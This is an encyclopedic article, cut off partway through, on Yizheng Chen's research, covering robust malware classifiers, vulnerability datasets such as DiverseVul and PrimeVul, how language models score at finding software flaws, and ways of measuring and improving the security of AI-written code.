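# Yizheng Chen: From Machine Learning for Security to the Security of AI-Written Code

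## Training and research on malware detection, to 2023

Yizheng Chen is a computer scientist and assistant professor at the University of Maryland. She studies how well language models find vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker make software do something its owner did not intend) and how AI agents might help defend software. Her research up to 2023 dealt mostly with an older problem, detecting malicious software whose makers try to evade detection.

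### Education and posts

Chen told the University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS, 2023) that she became interested in security in middle school, when she found Windows malware on a home computer and worked out how to remove it. She has a bachelor's degree in information security from Fudan University in Shanghai, according to the Maryland Cybersecurity Center's directory (*Chen, Yizheng*). She then earned a doctorate in computer science at the Georgia Institute of Technology, defending her thesis, *Improving Robustness of DNS Graph Clustering Against Noise*, in October 2017. Her co-advisers were Manos Antonakakis and Wenke Lee (Georgia Tech, *PhD Defense by Yizheng Chen*, 2017).

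She then held two postdoctoral posts. The first was at Columbia University, which she gave as her affiliation on papers from April and December 2019, both with the Columbia computer scientist Suman Jana. By May 2021 she was at the University of California, Berkeley, working with David Wagner. She began DiverseVul, a dataset of vulnerable code, there before moving to Maryland in the autumn of 2023.

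Yizheng Chen's University of Maryland profile lists a Google ASPIRE Award, an Anita Borg Memorial Scholarship and a best paper runner-up award from ACM CCS, a leading security conference where two of the papers below appeared.

### How attackers defeat a detector

Malware is software with a malicious purpose, such as stealing data or locking files for ransom. Most of Chen's early research concerns classifiers, trained models that sort inputs into classes such as malicious and harmless. A malware classifier produces a false positive when it flags a harmless file as malicious, and a false negative when it misses a piece of malware. Because harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones, even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. At a rate of 0.5%, a scanner that checks a million harmless documents raises 5,000 false alarms.

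Malware detection is also difficult because, unlike in handwriting recognition, the people who write malware want the classifier to fail. Researchers call an attempt to fool a classifier by altering its input an evasion attack. Robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer despite such attacks.

Chen's doctoral work used records of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses of machines. These records form a graph that links each computer to the domain names it looked up. Clustering, which groups similar items without needing labels for all of them, can pick out names that the same infected machines use. Her thesis was about noise in such graphs, some of which occurs naturally in data collected over years and some of which attackers add on purpose. In work on the first kind, according to Georgia Tech's summary,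 she developed a clustering technique to estimate what advertisers lost to TDSS/TDL4, a network of hijacked computers that generated fake advertisement views over four years.

In *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (2017), Chen, Monrose and colleagues attacked their own copy of Pleiades, a commercially deployed detector that Antonakakis had helped to build, to see how much harm deliberate noise could do. Pleiades looks for malware that finds its controllers by generating long lists of domain names and trying them. Most of those names do not exist, so the look-ups fail. The detector groups failed names that the same computers tried, and a classifier then uses the spelling patterns in each group to identify the malware family that produced it.

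The team tried two kinds of attack. In one, infected machines also look up decoy names in the same pattern as the real ones, so the resulting group is a useless mixture. In the other, the attacker divides the look-ups among the infected machines so that they have fewer names in common, and the group breaks up and blends into the background. Decoys make an infected machine busier and so easier to notice, while dividing the look-ups leaves the attacker with less control over the machines.

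It is harder to determine how much an attacker has to know here than with spam. A spammer can work out an email's features from the email alone, but the groups in Pleiades depend on everybody's traffic, which the attacker normally cannot see. Chen and colleagues therefore compared attackers who knew only their own infected machines and public information, attackers with a comparable network to practise on, and attackers who had stolen the defender's data. They used 12 days of records from a large US telecommunications company, covering an average of 262,000 computers a day.

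The version of Pleiades closest to the original mislabelled one of 267 malware clusters before the attacks and all of them after the decoy attack. Even attackers with the least knowledge could make 84% of clusters too noisy to use, and could use the splitting method to escape clustering 75% of the time. Simple defences, mainly choosing settings with attacks in mind, cut those figures to 0.2% and 25%. The usual way of choosing settings had considered only how well the system worked when nobody was attacking it.

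### Classifiers with provable robustness

At Columbia, Chen turned from attack to defence, using PDF malware as the test case. Classifiers of PDF malware had reached about 99% accuracy with under 0.1% false positives, yet trivial edits such as adding invisible metadata could defeat them. Retraining on evasive samples had worked poorly in earlier research, in one case pushing the false positive rate as high as 85%. Chen, Jana, Shiqi Wang and Dongdong She sought a proof that certain kinds of edit could never defeat a classifier, a stronger guarantee than resistance to known attacks.

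A PDF file is structured as a tree, with branches for pages, metadata, scripts and so on. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured the distance between two files by counting the branches directly under the root in which they differ. Inserting a thousand pages from a harmless document therefore produces a file at distance one from the original, because all the pages go into the same branch. Their insertion property requires the classifier to still detect a malicious file after any insertion within a single branch. A matching property covers deletions.

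Nobody could test such a property case by case. The pages branch alone accounts for 1,195 yes-or-no features, which gives 2^1195 combinations. The team instead used symbolic interval analysis, a method that passes a whole range of inputs through a neural network at once and computes limits that the output cannot exceed. If even the worst output within those limits means "malicious", no edit of that kind can succeed. The limits are deliberately too wide, so the method may fail to certify a file that is in fact safe, but it does not certify one that is unsafe. Training then minimises a sum of two errors:

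L = L(y, f(x)) + max L(y, f(x̃)), taken over every x̃ within distance k of x

Here x is the file, y is its true label, f is the network, and L is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The left-hand term keeps the network accurate on the original files, and the right-hand term penalises the largest loss an attacker could cause by editing them.

The main model was 99.74% accurate on the test data, and averaged over three properties, the team could verify the correct answer for 92.27% of malicious test files. Its false positive rate was 0.56%, eight times the 0.07% of an ordinary network on the same data. Attackers who ignored the one-branch limit could still evade the robust model, but one automated attack needed up to 21 times as many edits as it did against the ordinary network. Extending the guarantee to insertions in all but one branch raised the false positive rate to 2.3%.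 The dataset was small, with about 13,000 training files.

Some changes are harder or more expensive for attackers than others, but counting branches treats every edit alike. Buying a new domain name is cheaper for a spammer than renting a new server, and removing a digital signature from a file is far easier for a malware author than adding one from Microsoft. Chen worked with Wang, Jana, Weifan Jiang and Asaf Cidon to build such differences into decision trees, which security companies and researchers use widely. A decision tree sorts an input through a series of threshold tests, such as whether an account is more than 30 days old, and an ensemble combines the results of many trees.

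Ordinary decision-tree training picks, at each step, the feature threshold that best separates malicious examples from harmless ones. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019, revised 2021), Chen, Wang and colleagues have the defender first rate how hard it is for an attacker to raise or lower each feature. For every candidate threshold, the algorithm finds the examples that an attacker could push across it given these ratings, puts them on whichever side makes the split worse, and scores the threshold on that arrangement. A threshold on a feature that is easy to change tends to score badly, since many examples can cross it.

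The best of 19 models for detecting spam links on Twitter raised the cost of evasion to 10.6 times that of a model with ordinary training. The researchers calculated this cost from their own ratings, so the figure depends on how accurate those ratings are. When Chen and colleagues trained models to allow for larger changes by the attacker, accuracy generally fell and false positives rose, but robustness did not reliably improve.

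Both Columbia projects guaranteed robustness only near examples the researchers already had, so an attacker could look for an input unlike any of them. At Berkeley, Chen worked with Wagner, Jana, Wang, Yue Qin and Xiaojing Liao on global robustness, meaning properties that hold for every possible input. They presented their 2021 paper, *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, at CCS.

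One such property is monotonicity. Let F(x) be the score that a classifier gives to input x, with higher scores more suspicious. The classifier is monotonic in feature j if, for all inputs x and x′:

if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ, and xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every other feature i, then F(x) ≤ F(x′)

Increasing that feature while the others stay the same can never make the input look less malicious. This blocks attacks that disguise malware by adding things to it, if the defender has chosen the right features.

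The paper's running example is cryptojacking, in which a web page secretly uses visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such pages tend to use WebAssembly, a format for fast code in the browser, and many "web workers", which are background tasks, so a page with more workers should look more suspicious. In an invented example, a classifier's rules give +0.8 to a page with WebAssembly and at most one worker, but −0.2 to a page with WebAssembly and two or more workers. The classifier calls a page malicious if its score is zero or above. It would detect a mining page with one worker, which scores 0.8, but miss the same page with three workers, which scores −0.2.

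A verifier turns the classifier's rules and the property into equations and inequalities, then searches for this kind of pair. When it finds one, the training program adds a constraint, here that the score of the one-worker rule may not exceed that of the other. The program then makes the classifier as accurate as possible within all the constraints so far, perhaps by changing the two scores to +0.5 and +0.6, and runs the verifier again. One constraint covers many inputs, because all pages that trigger the same rules get the same score. If the verifier shows that no violating pair exists, this proves the property for every input. The program then adds another tree to make the classifier more capable, and repairs it again.

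Chen and colleagues formulated four further properties for the same procedure:

- Stability limits how far the score can move when an attacker changes a cheap feature.
- High confidence means that changing cheap features cannot rescue an input that the classifier is at least 98% sure is malicious.
- Redundancy forces the attacker to change features from several groups at once.
- Small neighbourhood means that slight changes to the features produce only a slight change in the score.

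The team studied 6,125 offers to sell Twitter accounts on an underground forum to decide which features were cheap to obtain. Accounts with names of four characters or fewer cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for longer names, so the researchers treated a very short name as expensive. The table shows how each property affected their classifier for Twitter spam accounts.

| Property enforced | Spam accounts caught | False positive rate |
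|---|---|---|
| None (standard tree ensemble) | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Stability | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| High confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% |
| Redundancy | 85.5% | 3.2% |
| Small neighbourhood | 83.9% | 2.5% |
| All five | 81.6% | 2.4% |

Enforcing all five properties together lowered the detection rate by 5.4 percentage points. The standard ensembles trained in about a minute, while the verified ones took a median of 29 hours on this dataset and three days on a larger dataset of spam links, where the team enforced only one property at a time. The procedure always stops, but it may stop without finding a classifier that meets the constraints. For monotonicity alone, an existing specialised method was faster and more accurate on the Twitter data, so the advance was in handling other properties and enforcing several at once. The proof also covers only the stated property.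 A monotonic classifier can still misclassify a spam account, and an attacker may have a cheap way to evade detection that no stated property rules out.

### Concept drift and the choice of what to label

A classifier with a guarantee of this kind still grows less accurate after training, as malware authors write new programs and makers of ordinary apps release new versions. Researchers call this concept drift. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A classifier trained on one year of Android apps scored 99% at first and 76% six months later.

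The usual solution is to retrain the classifier regularly on new examples, but human analysts have to label them and can examine only a small fraction of new apps. In active learning, the system selects which apps the analysts examine, commonly those about which the classifier is least certain. This rule can miss new kinds of malware, because a classifier can be confidently wrong about malware unlike any in its training data.

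The Berkeley team's alternative relies on similarity. They trained an encoder, a network that turns each app into a point in space, to respect three distances:

- Two malicious apps from the same family should lie as close together as possible.
- Two harmless apps, or two malicious apps from different families, should lie within a distance m.
- A malicious app and a harmless one should lie at least 2m apart.

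Earlier work had pushed different malware families as far from each other as from harmless apps. About half of a new family's samples could then end up in or near the harmless region. With the graded distances, a new family tends to land near other malware.

To choose apps for labelling, the system first predicts whether each new app is malicious and provisionally treats the prediction as correct. It then finds the most similar apps in the training data, whose true labels are known, and calculates how badly the new app's position fits the distance rules, adding a term for the classifier's uncertainty. The team calls the total a pseudo-loss. An app that lies between the malicious and harmless clusters has neighbours with conflicting labels, so its pseudo-loss is high and it goes to an analyst. A slightly altered member of a known family lies close to the rest of the family and doesn't need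 an analyst's attention. After each month's labelling, training continues from the existing model rather than from scratch, which gives the few new examples more influence.

The main test used apps from 2012 to 2018, about 90% of them harmless. With 200 labels a month, the false negative rate fell from 14% for the best earlier method to 9%, and the false positive rate from 0.86% to 0.48%. Chen and colleagues' system reached an F1 score of 89% with 50 labels a month, while earlier methods needed 400, which they reported as an eightfold saving in labelling. That ratio depends a good deal on the target score, because the best earlier method already scored 87.7% with 50 labels.

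The ransomware family Mecor illustrates where the improvement came from. In June 2014, Mecor accounted for 47% of the malware that the new system missed, and both the new system and the best earlier method missed every Mecor sample. The new system selected some Mecor samples for labelling that month, and its F1 score rose from 83% to 94% in July. The earlier method selected none, and its score stayed low for the rest of the year.

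The analysts in these tests were simulated. When the system asked for a label, the researchers supplied one from VirusTotal, which collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs, and assumed that those verdicts had become correct over time. In real use, an attacker could also submit apps designed to be selected for labelling, and so gradually shift what the classifier treats as harmless, even if the analysts label every one of them correctly. The paper leaves this problem open.

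Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, later reran the published code and reproduced the results. They then looked for test apps whose features exactly matched those of a training app, since a classifier can get these right just by memorizing the training data. These apps made up roughly 10% to 40% of each month's test data in the 2012–2018 collection and 10% to 30% in the 2019–2021 collection. Without them, the Berkeley method still had the best F1 scores. Its lead hardly changed on the older apps, but on the newer ones it shrank from 15.9 points to 2.6 with 50 labels a month, and from 9.1 to 6.3 with 200.

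Liu and colleagues argue that the reduced figures are the better measure of practical value, because analysts can catch known samples with simple signatures and need machine learning mainly for unfamiliar ones. With 200 labels a month, the Berkeley method missed 43% of the malware among the unfamiliar newer apps, compared with 49% for the strongest earlier method.

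## Testing whether language models can find software flaws, 2023 to 2026

Chen's earlier research used classifiers to detect malicious programs. Since 2023 she has worked mostly on vulnerabilities, which programmers usually create by accident in ordinary software. Language models trained on code looked promising for finding vulnerabilities, but researchers needed large sets of labelled examples to train and test them.

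### DiverseVul

Programmers record their changes to a project in batches called commits. A commit that fixes a vulnerability shows which code was at fault. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DiverseVul*, used thousands of such commits to build a dataset of functions (named blocks of code that each do one task) written in the programming languages C and C++.

The team took links to commits from two websites that track security problems, and discarded commits that introduced a flaw instead of fixing one. When a fixing commit changed a function, they labelled the old version vulnerable and the new version non-vulnerable. They also labelled unchanged functions in the same files non-vulnerable. The dataset had 18,945 vulnerable and 330,492 non-vulnerable functions from 797 projects. It covered 150 categories of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of types of software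 flaw. The most common was CWE-787, writing data outside the area of memory set aside for it.

Chen and colleagues trained 11 kinds of model on DiverseVul combined with five older datasets. The best, NatGen, had an F1 score of 47.2%. It caught 43.3% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the others, which would mean about 700 false alarms in a project with 20,000 functions. Training on code mattered more than model size. CodeT5 Small, which was trained to predict the names of variables and functions, scored 45.1% with 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while T5 Base, which was trained on English text, scored 42.3% with 220 million.

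These tests divided the functions at random, so the same project could appear in both training and testing. When the team kept 95 projects out of training, CodeT5 Small's F1 score fell from about 49% on familiar projects to 9.4% on the new ones. Penalizing missed vulnerabilities more heavily during training raised the score on new projects to 17.2%. Adding DiverseVul to the older data improved almost every model on new projects but hardly changed the best scores on familiar ones.

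The labels were also unreliable, because commits that fix vulnerabilities often tidy up or adapt code that has no flaw. The researchers checked 50 of the functions labelled vulnerable in DiverseVul by hand and found that only 60% were labelled correctly. Another 18% had changed for reasons unrelated to the vulnerability, and 12% had changed only to fit a repair elsewhere. In the remaining 10%, the flaw spread across several functions, so nobody could recognise it from one alone.

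### PrimeVul

Even so, DiverseVul's labels were better than most. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the datasets that researchers were using. Chen and Wagner were co-authors, as was Baishakhi Ray of Columbia, and the paper appeared in 2025 at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. In the popular BigVul dataset, 25% of the vulnerable labels were correct. The figure for CodeXGLUE was 24%, because many of the commits that people had picked out by hand were not security fixes. The exception was SVEN, a hand-labelled set with 94% correct labels, but it had only 803 vulnerable functions.

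Two other faults inflated the models' scores. In the CVEfixes dataset, 18.9% of the vulnerable functions in the test set were copies of training examples. Random splitting also let models train on later code and be tested on earlier code, which cannot happen in real use.

The team built a replacement, PrimeVul, in five steps:

1. They merged the security commits from BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul.
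2. They stripped the spaces, tabs and line breaks from each function and computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the text. If the hash was the same before and after a commit, only the layout had changed, and they dropped the function. They also dropped any function whose hash was already in the set.
3. They labelled a function vulnerable if it met either of two rules. One rule required it to be the only function that a security commit changed. The other relied on the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue in which experts describe known flaws. The description had to name the function, or else name its file when the commit changed no other function there.
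4. They labelled the repaired versions benign, along with unchanged functions from the same commits. Commits in which no function met either rule dropped out.
5. They sorted everything by date. The oldest 80% became training data, the next 10% served for tuning, and the newest 10% became the test set. Functions from one commit always stayed together.

PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions. In hand-checked samples of 50, the single-function rule gave the right label 86% of the time and the database rule 92%. Chen's group later reused the labelling method in SecRepoBench, a test of AI-written code.

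A later audit was less favourable to the datasets as a whole. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild the old software and try to trigger each supposed flaw in BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul. This Chen is Sheng Chen of the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, not Yizheng Chen. The agents confirmed 57.2% of the 35,849 "vulnerable" labels and corrected 19.0%, while most of the rest stayed undecided. An undecided label may still be right, since failing to trigger a flaw does not prove that it is absent. PrimeVul contributed only about a fifth of the labels, so the combined figures are weak evidence of its own accuracy.

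### How PrimeVul scores a detector

Ding and colleagues also objected to the usual scores, accuracy and F1. Vulnerable functions are so rare in the PrimeVul test set that a program that labeled every function harmless would be 97.3% accurate. StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was 97.0% accurate after training. F1 is harder to inflate this way, but it combines missed flaws and false alarms in one number, and developers who face too many false alarms may ignore them all.

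The researchers therefore proposed the Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S), the share of vulnerable functions that a detector misses when its false alarms stay within a fixed low rate. They chose a limit of 0.5%:

VD-S = FN / (FN + TP), with the detector's threshold set so that FP / (FP + TN) ≤ 0.5%

FN is the number of vulnerable functions the detector misses, and TP is the number it catches. FP is the number of benign functions it wrongly flags, and TN is the number it correctly passes. A lower VD-S is better.

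The test set has 25,216 benign functions, so the limit allows about 126 false alarms. At that setting, StarCoder2 had a VD-S of 89.64%, meaning it missed about 623 of the 695 vulnerable functions. It caught about 72, so more of its alarms could have been false than real.

A second test pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version, which shares at least 80% of its text. The detector judges the two separately and gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable one and clears the repaired one. A detector that has only learned what risky code tends to look like will usually give both versions the same answer, and so get no credit.

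### Scores in 2024 and since

The first PrimeVul results were poor. After training on BigVul, StarCoder2 had an F1 score of 68.26% on BigVul's test and 3.09% on PrimeVul's. Training on PrimeVul raised the PrimeVul score only to 18.05%. F1 depends partly on how rare vulnerable functions are in the test. The pair score does not, yet it also fell, from 35.2% on BigVul to 2.3% on PrimeVul, with training on the matching dataset in each case. Changes to the training method, such as giving vulnerable examples more weight, left a smaller model's miss rate around 90%.

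GPT-4, told to reason step by step, judged 12.94% of pairs correctly, compared with 22.70% for random guessing. It flagged both functions as vulnerable in more than half of the pairs. The researchers concluded that the field needed fundamentally new approaches.

These scores are for models from 2023 and 2024, but much newer models have also done badly at judging single functions. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, September 2026) tested seven models on the same 200 PrimeVul pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 got 9% right and GPT-5.2 got 8%, while Qwen3-8B, a far smaller open model, got 17%.

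Their analysis also explains how random guessing can judge more pairs correctly than GPT-4. A detector that ignores the code and flags each function with probability p will judge p(1 − p) of the pairs correctly and get the same share the wrong way round. With p = 0.5, both shares are 25%. Models seldom reach 25% because they tend to give both functions in a pair the same answer. In the wider study, 64 of the 68 models did this more often than chance would predict. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones, so that random guessing scores zero for any value of p. GPT-4 reversed 8.33% of its pairs in 2024, which gives it a net score of 4.6 points, slightly better than guessing.

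Specialised detectors have done somewhat better. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) trained a small classifier, called a probe, to detect flaws from a language model's internal activity instead of asking the model for a verdict. They gave the model each function along with some information about the surrounding project. With the open model GLM-5.3-Flash, the probe judged 60.0% of functions correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and 22.3% of pairs. VulTriage, a slower system that calls the same model several times and looks up knowledge about flaws, judged 59.2% of functions and 26.0% of pairs correctly.

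| Detector | Source | PrimeVul pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul | Ding and colleagues | 2.3% |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | Ding and colleagues | 12.9% |
| Random guessing | Ding and colleagues | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Cichoń and Dmitruk | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Cichoń and Dmitruk | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Cichoń and Dmitruk | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | Cichoń and Dmitruk | 18% |
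| REVA with GLM-5.3-Flash | Lbath and Amini | 22.3% |
| VulTriage with GLM-5.3-Flash | Lbath and Amini | 26.0% |

The studies used different selections of pairs, so small differences between them mean little.

When Lbath and Amini asked models directly to judge the same material, accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower than with the probe. The models apparently represent something about vulnerabilities that their answers don't reflect, but it is less clear what. Cichoń and Dmitruk also built a probe and found that it responded to code added by repairs. Such a probe may partly be detecting what repaired code looks like.

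### Judging a function without its surroundings

PrimeVul's task may also be impossible to do well. A function that copies text into memory is dangerous unless every caller checks the text's length first. Those checks are in other functions, which are not part of the detector's input in the standard test. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports that nine in ten papers from the previous five years posed the problem this way. Its manual study of popular datasets found that whether a function was vulnerable could almost never be decided without further context. Many functions labeled "non-vulnerable" would also become vulnerable if other code called them incorrectly.

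Ding and colleagues had raised this objection to their own benchmark, PrimeVul. They wrote that it might be impossible to tell whether a function is vulnerable from its code alone, and recommended giving models more context. They also kept the records in PrimeVul that others would need to retrieve that context.

Extra context has not yet made much difference on PrimeVul. Removing the information about the surrounding project from REVA lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point, which was within the margin of error. However, that information was a fixed summary, and the detector could not search the project for whichever caller or check mattered.

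### Locus

Ding and colleagues had also suggested combining language models with established tools for analysing programs. Chen worked on such a project with Jie Zhu and Kexin Pei of the University of Chicago, among others. It uses fuzzing, which finds flaws by running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. A directed fuzzer tries to reach one suspicious place in the program and keeps altering the inputs that seem to bring it closer. Closeness is hard to measure because a program may have to pass through a long series of states before the flaw can appear.

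*Locus* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used an AI agent to write intermediate conditions for the fuzzer to meet on the way to its target. For example, an old flaw in libpng, a library that reads PNG images, can appear only if one of the file's chunks is a palette, which lists the image's colours. Existing fuzzers treated the code that reads palettes as no closer to the target than the code for several other chunks, so they wasted time on files without a palette.

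The agent explored the code with search tools and wrote a condition that stops the run if the program has found no palette. At first it put the condition just before the flaw, where it saved almost no time because the program already made a similar check there. The agent then moved it earlier, to where the program begins reading the image data. The PNG standard requires the palette to come before that data, so a file with no palette by then cannot trigger the flaw. With this three-line change, a fuzzer called AFLGo needed about 2.5 hours to trigger the flaw, down from 20.

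A wrong condition would make the fuzzer throw away the inputs it is looking for. If ψ is the target state and φ is the agent's condition, every run that reaches ψ must also satisfy φ. Locus checks this by symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and works out what would send the program down each path. It uses a tool called KLEE to search for a path that violates φ and still reaches ψ. If KLEE finds one, the agent has to try again. Complex programs can have too many paths to search, so passing the check does not guarantee that a condition is right.

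In a trial on five flaws, unchecked conditions caused a fuzzer called SelectFuzz to miss three of them for 24 hours. It found each of those three in less than two and a half hours when the conditions were checked.

Locus sped up the search for a standard set of known flaws by an average of 41.6 times across eight fuzzers. A few extreme cases account for much of that average. The gain for individual fuzzers ranged from 5.5 to 214 times, and many single flaws showed a gain of less than three times. The timings also exclude preparation. In the most extreme case, a flaw in an audio library, the search time fell from 7,764 seconds to about 5, a gain of more than 1,700 times. Preparing that library took about eight minutes, and including that time reduces the gain to roughly 15 times. The agent's language model use cost an average of $0.72 per target.

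The team then tried Locus on widely used software that others had already fuzzed heavily. It helped find seven previously unpatched vulnerabilities, four in the VLC media player and the rest in the libraries libarchive and libming. (The paper's abstract gives eight, but its results and conclusion give seven.) Without Locus, the fuzzer AFL++ found two of the seven in the same time, and SelectFuzz found three.

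### What AI systems now find in real software

Locus needs a target, which in these trials came from another analysis tool or from the site of an earlier bug. By 2025, AI agents could also find vulnerabilities without being told where to look. Zhang and Chen report that in that year's AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, autonomous systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code and patched 43 of them.

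Agents had already begun to find previously unknown flaws in real software. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the evidence up to November 2026 in *SoK*, note that Google's Big Sleep agent reported such flaws as early as 2024. They also report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, almost always without human help, including some in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. Independent security firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed. Anthropic restricted the model to selected partners, but open models were not far behind. In October 2026, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro reported flaws in one codebase in production use, and 94.5% of its reports proved correct.

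Such figures are compatible with single-digit scores on PrimeVul. An agent can read the whole project, run the program and build an input that triggers the flaw before it reports anything, while a model in the PrimeVul test must judge one isolated function. The 90.6% is also only the share of assessed reports that were right. It does not account for flaws the model overlooked, whose number is unknown, whereas PrimeVul's scoring includes every missed flaw.

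Public vulnerability records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Only 2,290 of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, but most records list no tool, so Lbath and colleagues could not determine how much of the increase is due to AI. Repairs have been slower when the finder does not control the code. Of 3,216 findings that Anthropic sent directly to outside maintainers, 165 had a fix by November 2026.

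## Measuring the security of code that AI writes, 2024 to 2026

Chen's group at Maryland has also studied how often models write vulnerable code. Code LLMs, large language models that read and write code, learn from code written by people, including its mistakes. In an early test by Hammond Pearce and colleagues, 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot completed were vulnerable.

In *Insecurity of AI Coding Assistants*, a lecture to Maryland students, Chen (2026) showed one such mistake. The prompt asked for a C function that returns the character at a given position in an array, or −1 if the position is out of bounds. The completed function returned −1 only when the position was greater than the array's size. C counts positions from zero, so the last valid position in a three-character array is 2. Position 3 passes the check, and the function reads memory beyond the array. The function handles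 every valid request correctly, so ordinary tests can easily miss the flaw.

### The fault in the security rate

Researchers used to compare models by their "security rate", the share of secure programs among the distinct ones that compile. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Chen's group, identified two faults in this measure. It leaves out duplicates, so a model that writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once scores 50%, although a developer would get secure code one time in ten. It also ignores whether the programs work, so a model can score well by writing only comments, which do nothing and therefore count as secure.

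Their replacement builds on pass@k, the standard measure of correctness. Suppose a model writes n programs for a task and c of them pass the tests of function. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k programs drawn from the n is correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that all k programs fail. For secure-pass@k, the group replaced c with sp, the number of programs that pass both the function tests and the security check:

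secure-pass@k = 1 − C(n − sp, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

When k is 1, the formulas reduce to c/n and sp/n. Suppose a model writes ten different programs that all compile. Seven are secure, six are correct and three are both. The security rate is 70%, pass@1 is 60% and secure-pass@1 is 30%. Secure-pass@3, which allows three tries, is 71%, but the developer would still have to work out which program was both secure and correct.

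### CodeGuard+

The new measure needed tasks with both function and security checks. Fu and colleagues built CodeGuard+ from two older sets of security prompts, and wrote function tests for each prompt. Its 91 prompts are in C, C++ and Python and cover 34 CWEs. The team had to make vague prompts more precise. For example, one prompt was for a web page that unsubscribes an email address, and they specified that this meant deleting the address from the database. To check security, they used CodeQL and Sonar, two static analysers, which examine code without running it. A program counted as secure only if neither tool reported a vulnerability.

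CodeGuard+ showed that SVEN, then the leading defence, brought a much smaller gain when code had to be correct as well as secure. SVEN places a short series of trained numbers before the prompt to steer a model towards secure code. On CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, it raised the security rate by 18.26 points, from 53.65% to 71.91%, but secure-pass@1 by only 3.07 points, from 26.07% to 29.14%. (Chen's lecture slides give 2.07, but the paper's scores give 3.07.) Pass@1 fell from 49.89% to 42.95%.

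One prompt asked for a web page that greets a user by name. SVEN's security rate on this prompt was 100%, compared with 22.8% for plain CodeGen. But only 4% of SVEN's programs were both secure and correct, compared with 18% for plain CodeGen.

### Constrained decoding

A code LLM produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a separate procedure called decoding turns these probabilities into a program. Fu and colleagues tried two methods of changing the decoding so that the program had to contain some phrases and avoid others. For example, to prevent the array mistake described above, they required the program to check that the position is at least zero and less than the array's size.

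Constrained Beam Sampling generates code from left to right, keeping several partial programs at once. At each step it extends them with randomly sampled tokens, excluding any that could lead to a forbidden phrase. It also creates versions in which it forces the next piece of a required phrase. It then groups the candidates by how much of the required phrases they contain and keeps likely ones from each group, so that more natural-looking programs don't crowd out the forced ones.

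The other method adapts MuCoLa, a technique for ordinary text. It starts with a complete draft and repeatedly adjusts all the tokens together, making the program more probable while bringing it closer to the constraints. This should suit security, because when a program is half-written, an input check may still come later. But much of the resulting code did not work. The method had trouble distinguishing "[" from "(", and it could put a required phrase in the wrong place. For example, a check that a memory address is valid is useless if it comes after the program has used the address.

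| Model | Decoding | pass@1 | secure-pass@1 | Security rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | Nucleus sampling (the usual method) | 49.89% | 26.07% | 53.65% |
| CodeGen with SVEN | Nucleus sampling | 42.95% | 29.14% | 71.91% |
| CodeGen | Beam sampling, no constraints | 61.35% | 33.77% | 54.08% |
| CodeGen | Constrained Beam Sampling | 61.05% | 51.25% | 79.12% |
| StarCoder2-3B | Beam sampling, no constraints | 77.62% | 46.12% | 55.80% |
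| StarCoder2-3B | Constrained Beam Sampling | 70.79% | 59.56% | 70.79% |
| StarCoder2-3B | MuCoLa | 46.07% | 39.60% | 80.17% |
| GPT-4 | Nucleus sampling | 70.13% | 47.45% | 63.67% |

Switching CodeGen to beam sampling, with no security measures, improved secure-pass@1 by more than SVEN did. With constraints, all six ordinary open models scored higher than GPT-4 did without them. The researchers wrote the constraints knowing which vulnerability each prompt was likely to produce. They consider an undergraduate security course sufficient preparation, but a developer would still have to anticipate the vulnerability. The method also generated up to 100 programs per prompt to obtain ten that met the constraints. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation* that the method can prevent only vulnerabilities that a rule about particular tokens can capture.

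### SecRepoBench

The CodeGuard+ prompts are short, self-contained files. In a real project, whether a line is safe can depend on code elsewhere, as the PrimeVul team had found when testing detectors. Shen, Dilgren and colleagues (2026), in *SecRepoBench*, therefore set 318 tasks in 27 real C and C++ projects, covering 15 CWEs. They started from ARVO, a collection of more than 5,000 vulnerabilities that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found by fuzzing. For each task, the group:

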